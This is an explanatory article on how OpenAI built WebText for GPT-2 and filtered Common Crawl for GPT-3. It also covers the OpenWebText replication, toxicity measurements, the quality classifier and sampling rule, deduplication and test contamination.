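# WebText and Common Crawl: how OpenAI chose training text for GPT-2 and GPT-3

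## Why OpenAI passed over Common Crawl in 2019

WebText is the collection of web pages on which the AI company OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It contains about 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, all linked from the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI built WebText because it judged the obvious alternative, a much larger free archive called Common Crawl, too poor in quality. In 2020, OpenAI used Common Crawl for GPT-3, but with a filter trained on WebText to recognize good text. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) examined 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered form of Common Crawl.

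### What a language model takes from its text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads a passage as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates, at each point, how likely each possible next token is. The probability of a whole passage *x* with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of those estimates:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

During training, a program uses a large amount of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Nobody labels the text or grades the predictions. The model learns about grammar or geography only because doing so improves its predictions on the pages it was given.

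*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes an attempt to build a single model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without being trained specifically for those tasks. Most earlier language models had trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. The researchers speculated that ordinary writing contains many accidental demonstrations of such tasks. One page in WebText, for instance, quotes a man saying "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then gives the English in brackets. Predicting the words in brackets amounts to translating the French. Such demonstrations are scattered thinly over many kinds of writing, so the researchers needed text that was both plentiful and varied.

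OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in what remained. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was well below the 33.5 of the best system trained without translated examples, but better than Radford and colleagues had expected.

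For size and variety, Common Crawl was hard to beat. It is a nonprofit, founded in 2007, whose automated crawler has been collecting web pages since 2008 and whose archive anyone may download. Common Crawl's *January 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019), posted about two weeks before GPT-2 appeared, lists 2.85 billion pages for that one crawl. The plain text extracted from them filled about 8 tebibytes even after compression, some 200 times the size of WebText. (The crawls have not grown much in page count since: Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report 2.14 billion.)

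Common Crawl does not select pages for the quality of their writing. It ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate a domain from all the others, and takes more pages from higher-ranked domains. Baack explains that Common Crawl deliberately leaves filtering to its users, because a researcher who studies hate speech, for example, needs an archive that contains it. Common Crawl intervenes manually only against spam, which can trap the crawler. The resulting data includes navigation menus, error messages and text repeated many times, and much of it is not in English. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) puts English at about 45% of the documents in the crawls it sampled.

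### The argument in the GPT-2 paper

Radford and colleagues spend only a few sentences on Common Crawl. They call web archives a promising source of "diverse and nearly unlimited text", many orders of magnitude larger than the language modelling datasets then in use, but object that the archives have "significant data quality issues". They cite Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google Brain, who had used Common Crawl the year before and noted a large number of documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible". Radford and colleagues saw "similar data issues" in their own initial experiments with the archive, but they do not describe those experiments or give any figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the problems showed up in a model's scores or only in the look of the pages.

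Trinh and Le had already tried the obvious remedy. They got their best results from a small part of Common Crawl, the documents most similar to their target test. Radford and colleagues call this approach pragmatic but did not copy it, because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform. This is the stronger of their two reasons, since a model meant for any task should not be trained on text chosen to suit one of them.

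OpenAI could have filtered Common Crawl for good writing in general, rather than taking the archive whole or cutting it down to fit one test. The GPT-2 paper calls filtering by hand exceptionally expensive, and does not discuss using a general-purpose classifier, as OpenAI did a year later. Instead, the company collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), says this led to higher data quality than in Common Crawl, but cites no measurement.

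So the published evidence on quality comes down to the citation.

### What Trinh and Le found

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) addresses the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," people see at once that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big," "it" becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it cannot show what "it" refers to, and the test's inventors hoped that only common sense could. The usual version of the test has 273 questions, and random guessing gets 50% of them right.

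Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and used a language model to compare the results. For example, the model calculated the probability of "is too big" following "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy", then did the same with "the suitcase" as the last noun. The method chose the noun that made the phrase more probable. It used no hand-written rules, so its answers depended entirely on what the model had learned from its training text. Trinh and Le tried several collections of text.

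One of these they cut out of Common Crawl to suit the test. They scored every document by how many runs of words it shared with the Winograd questions (the questions only, without the answers):

$$\text{Similarity}=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{4} n\,F_1(n)}{\sum_{n=1}^{4} n}$$

Here *n* is the number of words in a run, from one to four, and $F_1(n)$ measures the overlap at that length. It is usually the harmonic mean of the share of the document's runs that occur in the questions and the share of the questions' runs that occur in the document. Each overlap is multiplied by *n* and the total is divided by 10, so a match on four words such as "fit in the suitcase" counts four times as much as a match on "suitcase". A document with overlaps of 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005 at the four lengths would score 0.058. A perfect score is 1, but the best document in the archive reached only 0.083. It contained a story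 about a boy who whips a pony for refusing to jump a gate, with "he" or "him" in nearly every clause.

Trinh and Le kept the top 0.1% of the ranking, nearly a million documents, and named the collection STORIES because most of them were stories.

The remark that OpenAI cited comes from a one-paragraph appendix about this same ranking. Trinh and Le write that they saw a large amount of low-quality text "on the lower end of the ranking", in documents "mostly unintelligible or unrecognized by our vocabulary". They do not define the lower end or give a percentage. They conclude only that training on the whole of Common Crawl for commonsense tasks "might not be ideal". The rest of the paragraph is about the top of the ranking, where they had found and removed a document containing questions from another of their pronoun tests.

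The GPT-2 paper leaves out two details. The first is where the bad documents ranked. The score ranks pages by their resemblance to a set of short English sentences about people and objects, and reflects quality only incidentally. A chemistry lecture or a table of football results would score low even if the text were sound. Gibberish would score low too, but its presence at the bottom of the ranking is little evidence of how much of the archive is gibberish.

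Second, Radford and colleagues leave out the end of the sentence, quoting "mostly unintelligible" but not "or unrecognized by our vocabulary". Trinh and Le's models had a fixed vocabulary of 800,000 words drawn from English, which would leave out most words in other languages. Common Crawl had plenty of text in other languages. *CCNet* (2019), which sorted the February 2019 crawl by language, counted 706 million documents in English, 167 million in Russian and 105 million in German after cleaning. Trinh and Le do not say whether they removed other languages first. If they did not, a well-written Russian newspaper article would have been among their low-quality documents.

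Their experiments are better evidence than the appendix. Trinh and Le trained sets of models on five collections and ranked the collections by how well each set did. From worst to best the order was:

1. LM-1-Billion, a benchmark of single sentences in shuffled order
2. Common Crawl
3. the background passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset
4. books from Project Gutenberg
5. STORIES

Common Crawl came second to last, which supports OpenAI's suspicion, but the comparison is imperfect. To save time, Trinh and Le first trained their models on LM-1-Billion and reused whichever parts helped, so the models for the other collections did not start from scratch. They also evaluated the Common Crawl models after about 10 billion words, a small part of the archive.

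STORIES was itself drawn from Common Crawl, so the best of the five collections and the second worst came from the same archive and differed only in how the text was selected. A single model trained on STORIES answered 62.6% of the Winograd questions correctly, against 56.4% for the previous best single model. It also beat an ensemble of ten models trained on the other four collections, which got 61.5%, but only by three of the 273 questions. Adding four STORIES models to that ensemble raised its score to 63.7%, breaking the previous record of 52.8%.

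So the experiments count against using Common Crawl whole, but they also show that it contains very good training text for anyone who can find it. Trinh and Le found it by looking at the test questions first, which is what Radford and colleagues objected to. The paper also offers some support for OpenAI's other wish, for variety. When Trinh and Le compared ensembles of ten models, the one trained on a mixture of collections beat every ensemble trained on a single collection, including STORIES.

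### What GPT-2's scores can show

GPT-2's good results were consistent with WebText being the better choice. GPT-2 answered 70.7% of the Winograd questions correctly, 19 more questions than Trinh and Le's ensemble. It also set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was One Billion Word, the shuffled benchmark that had come last in Trinh and Le's ranking.

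But Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes, all on WebText, and the smallest did much worse. Most of the scores below are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text. Lower is better for perplexity, bits per byte and bits per character.

| Dataset | Earlier record | Smallest model (117 million parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
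| Children's Book Test, common nouns (% correct, higher is better) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 93.30 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.14 | 29.41 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| enwik8 (bits per byte) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

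Trained on the same text, the small model beats the earlier record on three of the eight datasets and the large model on seven. Good text was therefore clearly not sufficient for the large model's results, though it may have been necessary.

Most of the improvement over the old Winograd record also came as the model grew, while the training data stayed the same. Radford and colleagues warn that the test has only 273 questions, and refer readers to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018). Trichelair, Emami and colleagues later added GPT-2 models to their tests. The smallest scored 61.5%, no better than Trinh and Le's ten models without STORIES, and a version with 774 million parameters scored 69.2%.

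Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in 131 of the questions, where the sentence still makes sense after the swap but the right answer switches. On these questions, Trinh and Le's record ensemble fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap, close to guessing. The 774-million-parameter model fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, a smaller drop, but still one that a reader with common sense would not show. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had built the test, report that a system reached 90.1% on the same 273 questions by November 2019. They conclude that solving the questions is no proof of commonsense reasoning.

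Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-word runs from the Winograd questions and found only one question whose answer a page revealed, so leaked answers do not explain GPT-2's score. Architecture might explain part of it. Trinh and Le's record came from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, while GPT-2 is a Transformer, the design that has since become standard. The training text, the kind of network and the way of combining models all changed between the 63.7% and 70.7% results.

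Measuring how much of GPT-2's gain came from WebText would have required training the same model twice, once on WebText and once on an equal amount of Common Crawl. Other researchers later ran this kind of comparison with their own collections. Radford and colleagues report no such comparison and give no scores for the models in their initial experiments, so WebText's contribution to the gain is unknown.

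## How WebText was built from Reddit links, and how outsiders rebuilt it

Researchers outside OpenAI could not run the missing comparison either, because the company did not release WebText. They had only the GPT-2 paper's two-paragraph outline of how OpenAI made it. In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, followed the outline, made their own choices where it gave no details, and published the result as OpenWebText.

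### From a Reddit link to a training document

Suppose that in March 2016 a Reddit user posts a link to a 700-word local newspaper article about the repair of a lighthouse. The user posts it in a subreddit about sailing, one of thousands of separate communities on Reddit. Five users upvote the post and one downvotes it, so its karma is about 4, since karma is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

OpenAI began by gathering every outside link on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, 45 million in all. For GPT-2 it used a preliminary version of WebText with no links created after December 2017. Radford and colleagues do not say how many of the 45 million were newer than that. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) adds that OpenAI excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

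Gokaslan and Cohen took their links from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts. *OpenGPT-2* gives the cutoff as "more than 3 up-votes". Read literally, that is slightly stricter than OpenAI's cutoff, but Gehman and colleagues describe the students' cutoff as a karma of 3 or more. The two students also discarded links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. The lighthouse article passes the filters in both projects.

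The next step was to download each page and separate its main text from the menus, advertisements and layout code. OpenAI used two programs that try to do this, Dragnet and Newspaper, but does not explain how it combined them. Gokaslan and Cohen used only Newspaper, so the two projects could have got slightly different text from the same page. For example, one might have included photo captions that the other left out.

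Both projects kept only English pages. OpenAI has not described how it identified them; Gokaslan and Cohen used fastText, Facebook's language identifier. Both projects also removed Wikipedia. Many test datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a model trained on it might already have seen the test passages. Gokaslan and Cohen could not find out whether their filter matched OpenAI's.

Then came deduplication. OpenAI reports that it removed duplicates but not how. Gokaslan and Cohen turned each document into the set of all its five-word sequences and compared the sets. The usual measure for this kind of comparison is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

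$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They set the threshold at 0.5. If no sequence repeats, the 700-word lighthouse article has 696 five-word sequences. If a second newspaper reprints the first 420 words, the reprint has 416 sequences, all of which are in the original. The similarity is then 416/696, or 0.60, so the filter treats the two as duplicates. If it reprinted only the first 300 words, the similarity would be 296/696, or 0.43, and the filter would keep both.

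Eight million documents make about 32 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so Gokaslan and Cohen used locality-sensitive hashing. This method computes short codes for each document so that similar documents are likely to share a code, and only documents that share one need to be compared.

Finally, both projects cleaned the remaining documents. OpenAI calls this step "heuristic based cleaning" and doesn't give the rules it used. Gokaslan and Cohen removed every document with fewer than 128 tokens because shorter documents tended to be less coherent.

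The students' 128-token minimum was probably stricter than OpenAI's rule. In May 2019 OpenAI released a sample of WebText, too late for the students to use in designing their filter. When they examined its 260,000 documents, the shortest had 40 tokens and the longest 1,024. (They had counted tokens differently in their own filter, so 40 and 128 are not exactly comparable.) OpenWebText has no maximum length, and WebText may not have had one either. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so OpenAI could have cut the documents in the sample to fit. The lighthouse article is long enough for both collections, but a 60-word notice of the lighthouse's opening hours might have stayed in WebText and would have been left out of OpenWebText.

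The finished OpenWebText was almost exactly the size of WebText. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) lists 8,013,769 documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Two collections of the same size may still have little text in common.

### How close the copy came

Gehman and colleagues were able to search WebText itself. They found at least 2.3 million documents that appeared in both collections, an overlap of about 29%.

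The two collections share more pages than the 29% suggests, because the search was strict. It broke documents into five-character sequences and counted two documents as the same only if their Jaccard similarity reached 0.9. If OpenAI's software had kept a 200-word box about other lighthouses that Newspaper left out, the two versions of the article would probably score below 0.9, and the search would miss the match. Nobody has measured how many more pages the collections share.

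Some of the difference is surely real. Web pages change or disappear between downloads, and Gokaslan and Cohen mention no list of excluded subreddits. Gehman and colleagues also write that the two collections cover different but overlapping periods.

Gokaslan and Cohen also tested their copy by training a model, OpenGPT-2, on it. OpenGPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2, and most of its code comes from Grover, another large language model. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. This suggests that another 8 million pages chosen in much the same way work about as well as the ones OpenAI chose. It is not evidence that Reddit links are better than other sources of text, because both models were trained on pages linked from Reddit.

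In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training code and WebText, out of concern that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Gokaslan and colleagues objected that withholding a model works only if the model is hard to reproduce. They had reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and neither student had worked on language models before, so many other people could do the same. They also argued that large language models were the best tool available for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help people defend against misuse.

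When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it conceded that some researchers had the technical capacity to copy it, but argued that holding the model back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the AI community time to discuss the risks. The disagreement was over how many people could copy GPT-2, and how soon. OpenGPT-2 counts against OpenAI, since two students built it in about six months, but that was roughly as long as OpenAI had wanted for discussion. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November but did not release all of WebText.

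### What three karma measures

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI describe the karma threshold as an indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", not as a test of truth or good writing. The threshold is low. Reddit counts the poster's own vote, so a post reaches 3 karma with two more upvotes than downvotes from other users, who can vote on a headline without opening the page.

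Votes also mean different things in different subreddits. Users of a sailing subreddit vote for sailing stories, while users of a conspiracy-theory subreddit vote for articles that support the theory. Under OpenAI's rule, three karma counts the same in both, unless the subreddit is on the excluded list. The threshold does work well for leaving out pages that nobody would think of sharing, such as the error messages in Common Crawl.

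The Reddit users who voted on links were not representative of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% identified as liberal and 19% identified as conservative. These figures describe Reddit users in general, and those who post links and vote on them may differ.

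Those users mostly chose the pages rather than writing them, but Gururangan and colleagues argue that the writers were a narrow group too. Many of the pages are news, and in 2018 racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff.

Gururangan and colleagues counted 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText and found that 1% of them, about 3,100, supply 75% of the documents. These are the ten largest:

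| Domain | Documents | Share of OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| bbc.co.uk | 116,000 | 1.50% |
| theguardian.com | 115,000 | 1.50% |
| washingtonpost.com | 89,000 | 1.20% |
| nytimes.com | 88,000 | 1.10% |
| reuters.com | 79,000 | 1.10% |
| huffingtonpost.com | 72,000 | 0.96% |
| cnn.com | 70,000 | 0.93% |
| cbc.ca | 67,000 | 0.89% |
| dailymail.co.uk | 58,000 | 0.77% |
| go.com | 48,000 | 0.63% |

British and American news sites dominate the list. The ten domains together supply only about a tenth of the documents, however, so the table does not establish Gururangan and colleagues' claim that mainstream news forms the "overwhelming majority" of the collection. Blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news are also among the most common sources. Still, much of this text comes from professional writers and editors who follow a house style, which may be a good part of why WebText looked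 clean compared with Common Crawl.

OpenAI has published a list of WebText's 1,000 largest domains, which newspapers now cite in copyright suits. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) puts nytimes.com fifth, with 333,160 entries, and The Seattle Times and Newsday's *Complaint* (2026) puts seattletimes.com 221st. The nytimes.com figure would be 4% of WebText's 8 million documents but 0.7% of the 45 million links. The site supplies 1.1% of OpenWebText, which is closer to the share of links, so the list may well count links before cleaning. The judge had not yet decided in November 2026 whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

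### Toxic pages and unreliable news

Gehman and colleagues looked in the training text for the reason language models so readily produce abusive text. They ran WebText and OpenWebText through Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText and 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic, even though OpenAI had tried to keep offensive material out.

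Gehman and colleagues do not explain why WebText did worse than OpenWebText. The order depends partly on what is measured, because the program also scores insults, threats and so on separately. WebText had more profanity (4.1% of documents against 2.5%) and more insults (5.0% against 3.3%). OpenWebText had more threats (5.5% against 4.2%) and slightly more attacks on people's identity (5.5% against 5.0%).

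The scorer relies heavily on swearwords and other telltale vocabulary, so it can miss subtler abuse and flag harmless text. It tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. When three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents, they agreed with the scorer 88% of the time. Because the totals are only 2% and 4%, even a modest error rate could change them considerably. The comparison between the collections is probably more reliable than either total, since the same scorer was used for both.

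OpenWebText includes the address of each page, so Gehman and colleagues could also look up which subreddits had shared it. At least 212,000 of its documents, or 3%, had appeared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (hidden from ordinary browsing). WebText came without addresses, so they could trace only those of its documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of these had appeared on banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 on r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights.

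Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, after OpenAI had built WebText, so OpenAI could not have used the quarantine as a warning. A page shared there may also have been an ordinary news story that other subreddits shared. But documents from the banned and quarantined subreddits were substantially more toxic than the rest, as one would expect if votes reflect each community's tastes.

Votes were not a reliable guide to accuracy either. At least 272,000 of the documents found in both collections, about 12%, came from news sites independently rated as having low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites in OpenWebText also tended to have a larger share of toxic documents, though the correlation was moderate (−0.35). All these counts are minimums, because the ratings and the subreddit records were incomplete.

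### OpenWebText2

*OpenWebText* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) is still available to anyone as a 12.9-gigabyte compressed file. But according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, it has the same cutoff date as WebText, and its original code was no longer available when that page was written. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models and datasets, therefore wrote new software and published all of it. The group also kept pages in every language, labeled so that users could filter them, while WebText and OpenWebText had kept only English.

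The resulting collection, OpenWebText2, covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and is separate from WebText2, OpenAI's own expanded version of WebText. EleutherAI offers a raw version with 69.5 million documents and 194 gigabytes of text, from which it removed only duplicate URLs. For the cleaned version, it also required a combined Reddit score of at least 3 and removed near-duplicates. These two filters discarded about three quarters of the documents, leaving 17.1 million documents and 65.86 gigabytes. The New York Times counts 209,707 of its own pages in the cleaned version, or 1.23% of the documents, close to its 1.1% share of OpenWebText.

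## How GPT-3 returned to Common Crawl with a filter trained on WebText

### Too little WebText

OpenAI had also enlarged WebText. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes WebText2, which adds Reddit links from January to October 2018, again with a minimum of 3 karma. WebText2 contained 20.3 million documents, or 96 gigabytes of text, more than twice the size of the WebText used to train GPT-2. That is surprising growth for ten months of links, and the paper does not explain it. Radford and colleagues had called their WebText a preliminary version, so OpenAI may have cleaned the older pages less strictly the second time.

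Even the larger WebText2 was too small for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but WebText2 had only 19 billion. With WebText2 alone, GPT-3 would have trained on every page about 16 times. A large model trained repeatedly on the same pages starts to memorize them and overfit, which means its predictions keep improving on the training text but not on new text.

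Kaplan and colleagues had estimated how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. They trained models of many sizes on larger and smaller parts of WebText2 and arrived at this rule, where *D* is the number of tokens and *N* the number of parameters:

$$D \gtrsim 5000\,N^{0.74}$$

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the rule gives about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2. For GPT-3 it gives about 1 trillion, though this figure is rough because the largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. The rule also assumes that training continues until the model has nearly stopped improving, and Kaplan and colleagues recommend stopping large models well before then. OpenAI followed their advice, so GPT-3 needed fewer than a trillion tokens, but 19 billion was still far too few.

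Brown and colleagues put Common Crawl at nearly a trillion words, enough to train their largest models without using any passage twice. Their opinion of its quality had hardly changed since 2019. They write that unfiltered or lightly filtered versions "tend to have lower quality than more curated datasets", but again give no measurements. To improve the quality, they filtered Common Crawl, removed near-duplicates and mixed in other collections that they considered better.

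### Scoring a page

The filter starts with a quality classifier, which Brown and colleagues trained to tell good examples from bad ones. The good examples came from reference corpora such as the original WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web. They used unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the bad examples.

The classifier looks only at which words a page contains and how often. A program splits the page into words, and a fixed formula called a hash function assigns each word to one of a limited number of slots. If an article about a lighthouse repair uses "lighthouse" nine times, the slot for that word gets a count of 9 (or more, if another word happens to share the slot). A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, then turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1:

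$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the count in slot *j*, and the classifier learns the weights $w_j$ and the constant *b* from the examples. Words typical of the reference corpora get positive weights and raise the score, while words typical of raw Common Crawl get negative weights and lower it.

Word order has no effect on the score, so shuffling the words of the lighthouse article would make it unreadable without changing its score. The bad examples are also mixed in quality, since raw Common Crawl contains many well-written pages, including some that are in WebText. A high score therefore means that a page's vocabulary resembles that of the reference corpora, not necessarily that the page is well written.

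The classifier probably also acted as a language filter. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl only for quality, not for language, but English made up 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text. Even if all the other languages came from the Common Crawl part, that part would have been close to 90% English. In Common Crawl as a whole, less than half of the documents are in English. A classifier trained on the English pages of WebText would probably have given a Russian page a low score.

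### Keeping a page

Brown and colleagues could have kept every page above a certain score and discarded the rest. Instead they gave every page a chance, which rises steeply with its score. For each page, a program draws a random number and keeps the page if

$$\texttt{np.random.pareto}(\alpha) > 1 - s$$

with α set to 9. The function on the left belongs to NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. Despite its name, it does not draw from the classical Pareto distribution, whose smallest value is usually 1. If it did, every draw would be at least 1 and the filter would keep practically everything. It draws from a shifted version called the Lomax distribution, which starts at zero. The probability that a Lomax draw exceeds a number *x* is $(1+x)^{-\alpha}$. Putting $1-s$ in place of *x* gives the chance of keeping a page:

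$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-9}$$

A page with a score of 0.9, for example, has a 42% chance ($1.1^{-9}$) of being kept. The table also shows the chances for α = 3, which keeps many more pages.

| Score | Chance at α = 9 | Chance at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At α = 9, a page needs a score of about 0.92 to have an even chance of being kept, but about 2,000 out of a million pages that score zero still get through. Brown and colleagues wanted to include some documents unlike the reference corpora. A page might score low because it is gibberish, or because it is a good page about something that Reddit users seldom link to. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so the random draw lets in a few pages of each kind.

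They chose 9 to match the distribution of the scores that the classifier gave to WebText, presumably so that the pages they kept would have a similar mix of high and low scores. They report that the filter improved the model's predictions on several kinds of text unlike its training data. They do not name the texts, give any figures, or compare the random draw with a simple cutoff. Readers have to trust the result, as they do with OpenAI's 2019 experiments on Common Crawl.

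OpenAI did not report what share of pages its filter kept, but EleutherAI did for its own version. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gibibyte collection of mostly English text from 22 sources, one of which is filtered Common Crawl. EleutherAI used the same random rule with a slightly different classifier, which looked at pairs of words as well as single ones. Its good examples came from OpenWebText2. Using the whole Pile as good examples instead made little difference to the scores.

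Here is the share of documents that the filter kept at each setting:

| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 58.9% | 36.5% | 23.9% | 16.7% | 12.4% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 6.0% |

At OpenAI's setting of α = 9, the copy kept 6.0% of documents. Gao and colleagues used 3, which kept 23.9%, about four times as many. They had processed only a small part of Common Crawl, and 3 gave them the amount of text they needed. The figures also show how little of Common Crawl resembled pages popular on Reddit. At α = 1, the copy kept only 58.9% of documents. Even a page with a score of zero has a 50% chance of being kept at that setting, so the average score was 0.3 at most.

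### Removing duplicates

Brown and colleagues next used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from each collection, with the same word slots as the classifier. MinHash is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, the technique Gokaslan and Cohen had used for OpenWebText. It applies a hash function to every item in a document and records only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity.

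OpenAI used ten hash functions. If two documents have a similarity of 0.6, the chance that they disagree on all ten is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so a program can safely ignore pairs that don't agree on any of them. Gao and colleagues, who also used ten hashes, estimated that comparing every pair of their documents would have taken several hundred thousand years.

OpenAI also removed Common Crawl pages that closely matched WebText. The filter would have scored these pages very high and kept most of them, so GPT-3 would have trained on them in both collections.

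Deduplication shrank OpenAI's collections by 10% on average. Gao and colleagues found far more duplicates, 26% in their part of Common Crawl and 28% in OpenWebText2. They counted documents as duplicates at a similarity of about 0.5. OpenAI does not give its threshold, but it may have found fewer duplicates because it required a higher similarity.

### How much text was left

Brown and colleagues started with text from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019, which took up 45 terabytes compressed. They ended with 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. Forty-five terabytes is surprisingly little for 41 crawls, since the text of the January 2019 crawl alone filled about 8 tebibytes. Brown and colleagues mention "shards" of the monthly crawls, so they may have used only part of each.

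"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not specify whether the 570 gigabytes are compressed too, but they probably are. WebText2 has about 4.2 bytes of text per token, and at that rate 400 billion tokens would take up about 1.7 terabytes uncompressed. If the 570 gigabytes are compressed, OpenAI kept about 1.3% of the text it started with.

That is much less than the 6.0% in EleutherAI's version at the same setting. Language probably explains part of the gap, because Gao and colleagues discarded non-English pages before filtering. If 45% of pages are in English, 6.0% of those is 2.7% of all pages. The two groups also used different classifiers and different programs to extract the text, and either difference could account for the rest.

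### What GPT-3 read

Brown and colleagues did not use their collections in proportion to size. They drew more often on those they considered better:

| Collection | Share of training | Tokens | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

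Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet, and Brown and colleagues do not describe them further. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

WebText2 made up less than 4% of the available tokens but 22% of those used to train GPT-3. On average, training used each WebText2 token 6.6 times as often as each Common Crawl token. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting from this repetition in exchange for better text. WebText therefore influenced GPT-3 both as the classifier's model of good text and, in its enlarged form, as training text.

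The published figures for WebText2 are inconsistent. A 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which is 3.5 times the 19 billion in the table, not the published 2.9 times. Rounding cannot explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues had counted 22.9 billion tokens in WebText2, and 66 billion is 2.9 times that. Brown and colleagues may have calculated the repetitions from the older count and listed the size after removing duplicates. If 3.5 is correct, GPT-3's training went through WebText2 nearly eight times as often as Common Crawl.

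OpenAI also had more filtered text than it needed. It trained GPT-3 on only about 180 billion of the 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, so a filter twice as strict would still have supplied enough. OpenAI could also have reached 300 billion training tokens without Common Crawl by going through the 89 billion tokens in the other four collections 3.4 times, as it did with Wikipedia. But most of those tokens were in Books2, which OpenAI used as sparingly as Common Crawl, and the training text would have included far fewer kinds of web page.

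### Test questions in the training text

A larger collection is more likely to contain the questions researchers later use to test the model. A model trained on a question and its answer may answer correctly from memory.

Radford and colleagues had found eight-word matches in WebText for ten of the 273 Winograd questions, though two were coincidences and only one question appeared with its answer. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for nine-word matches and found them for 164 questions, or 60%. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 45%.) They confirmed by hand that 132 of the questions were in the training text, though in a different format from the one they used for testing. They do not say how many appeared with their answers.

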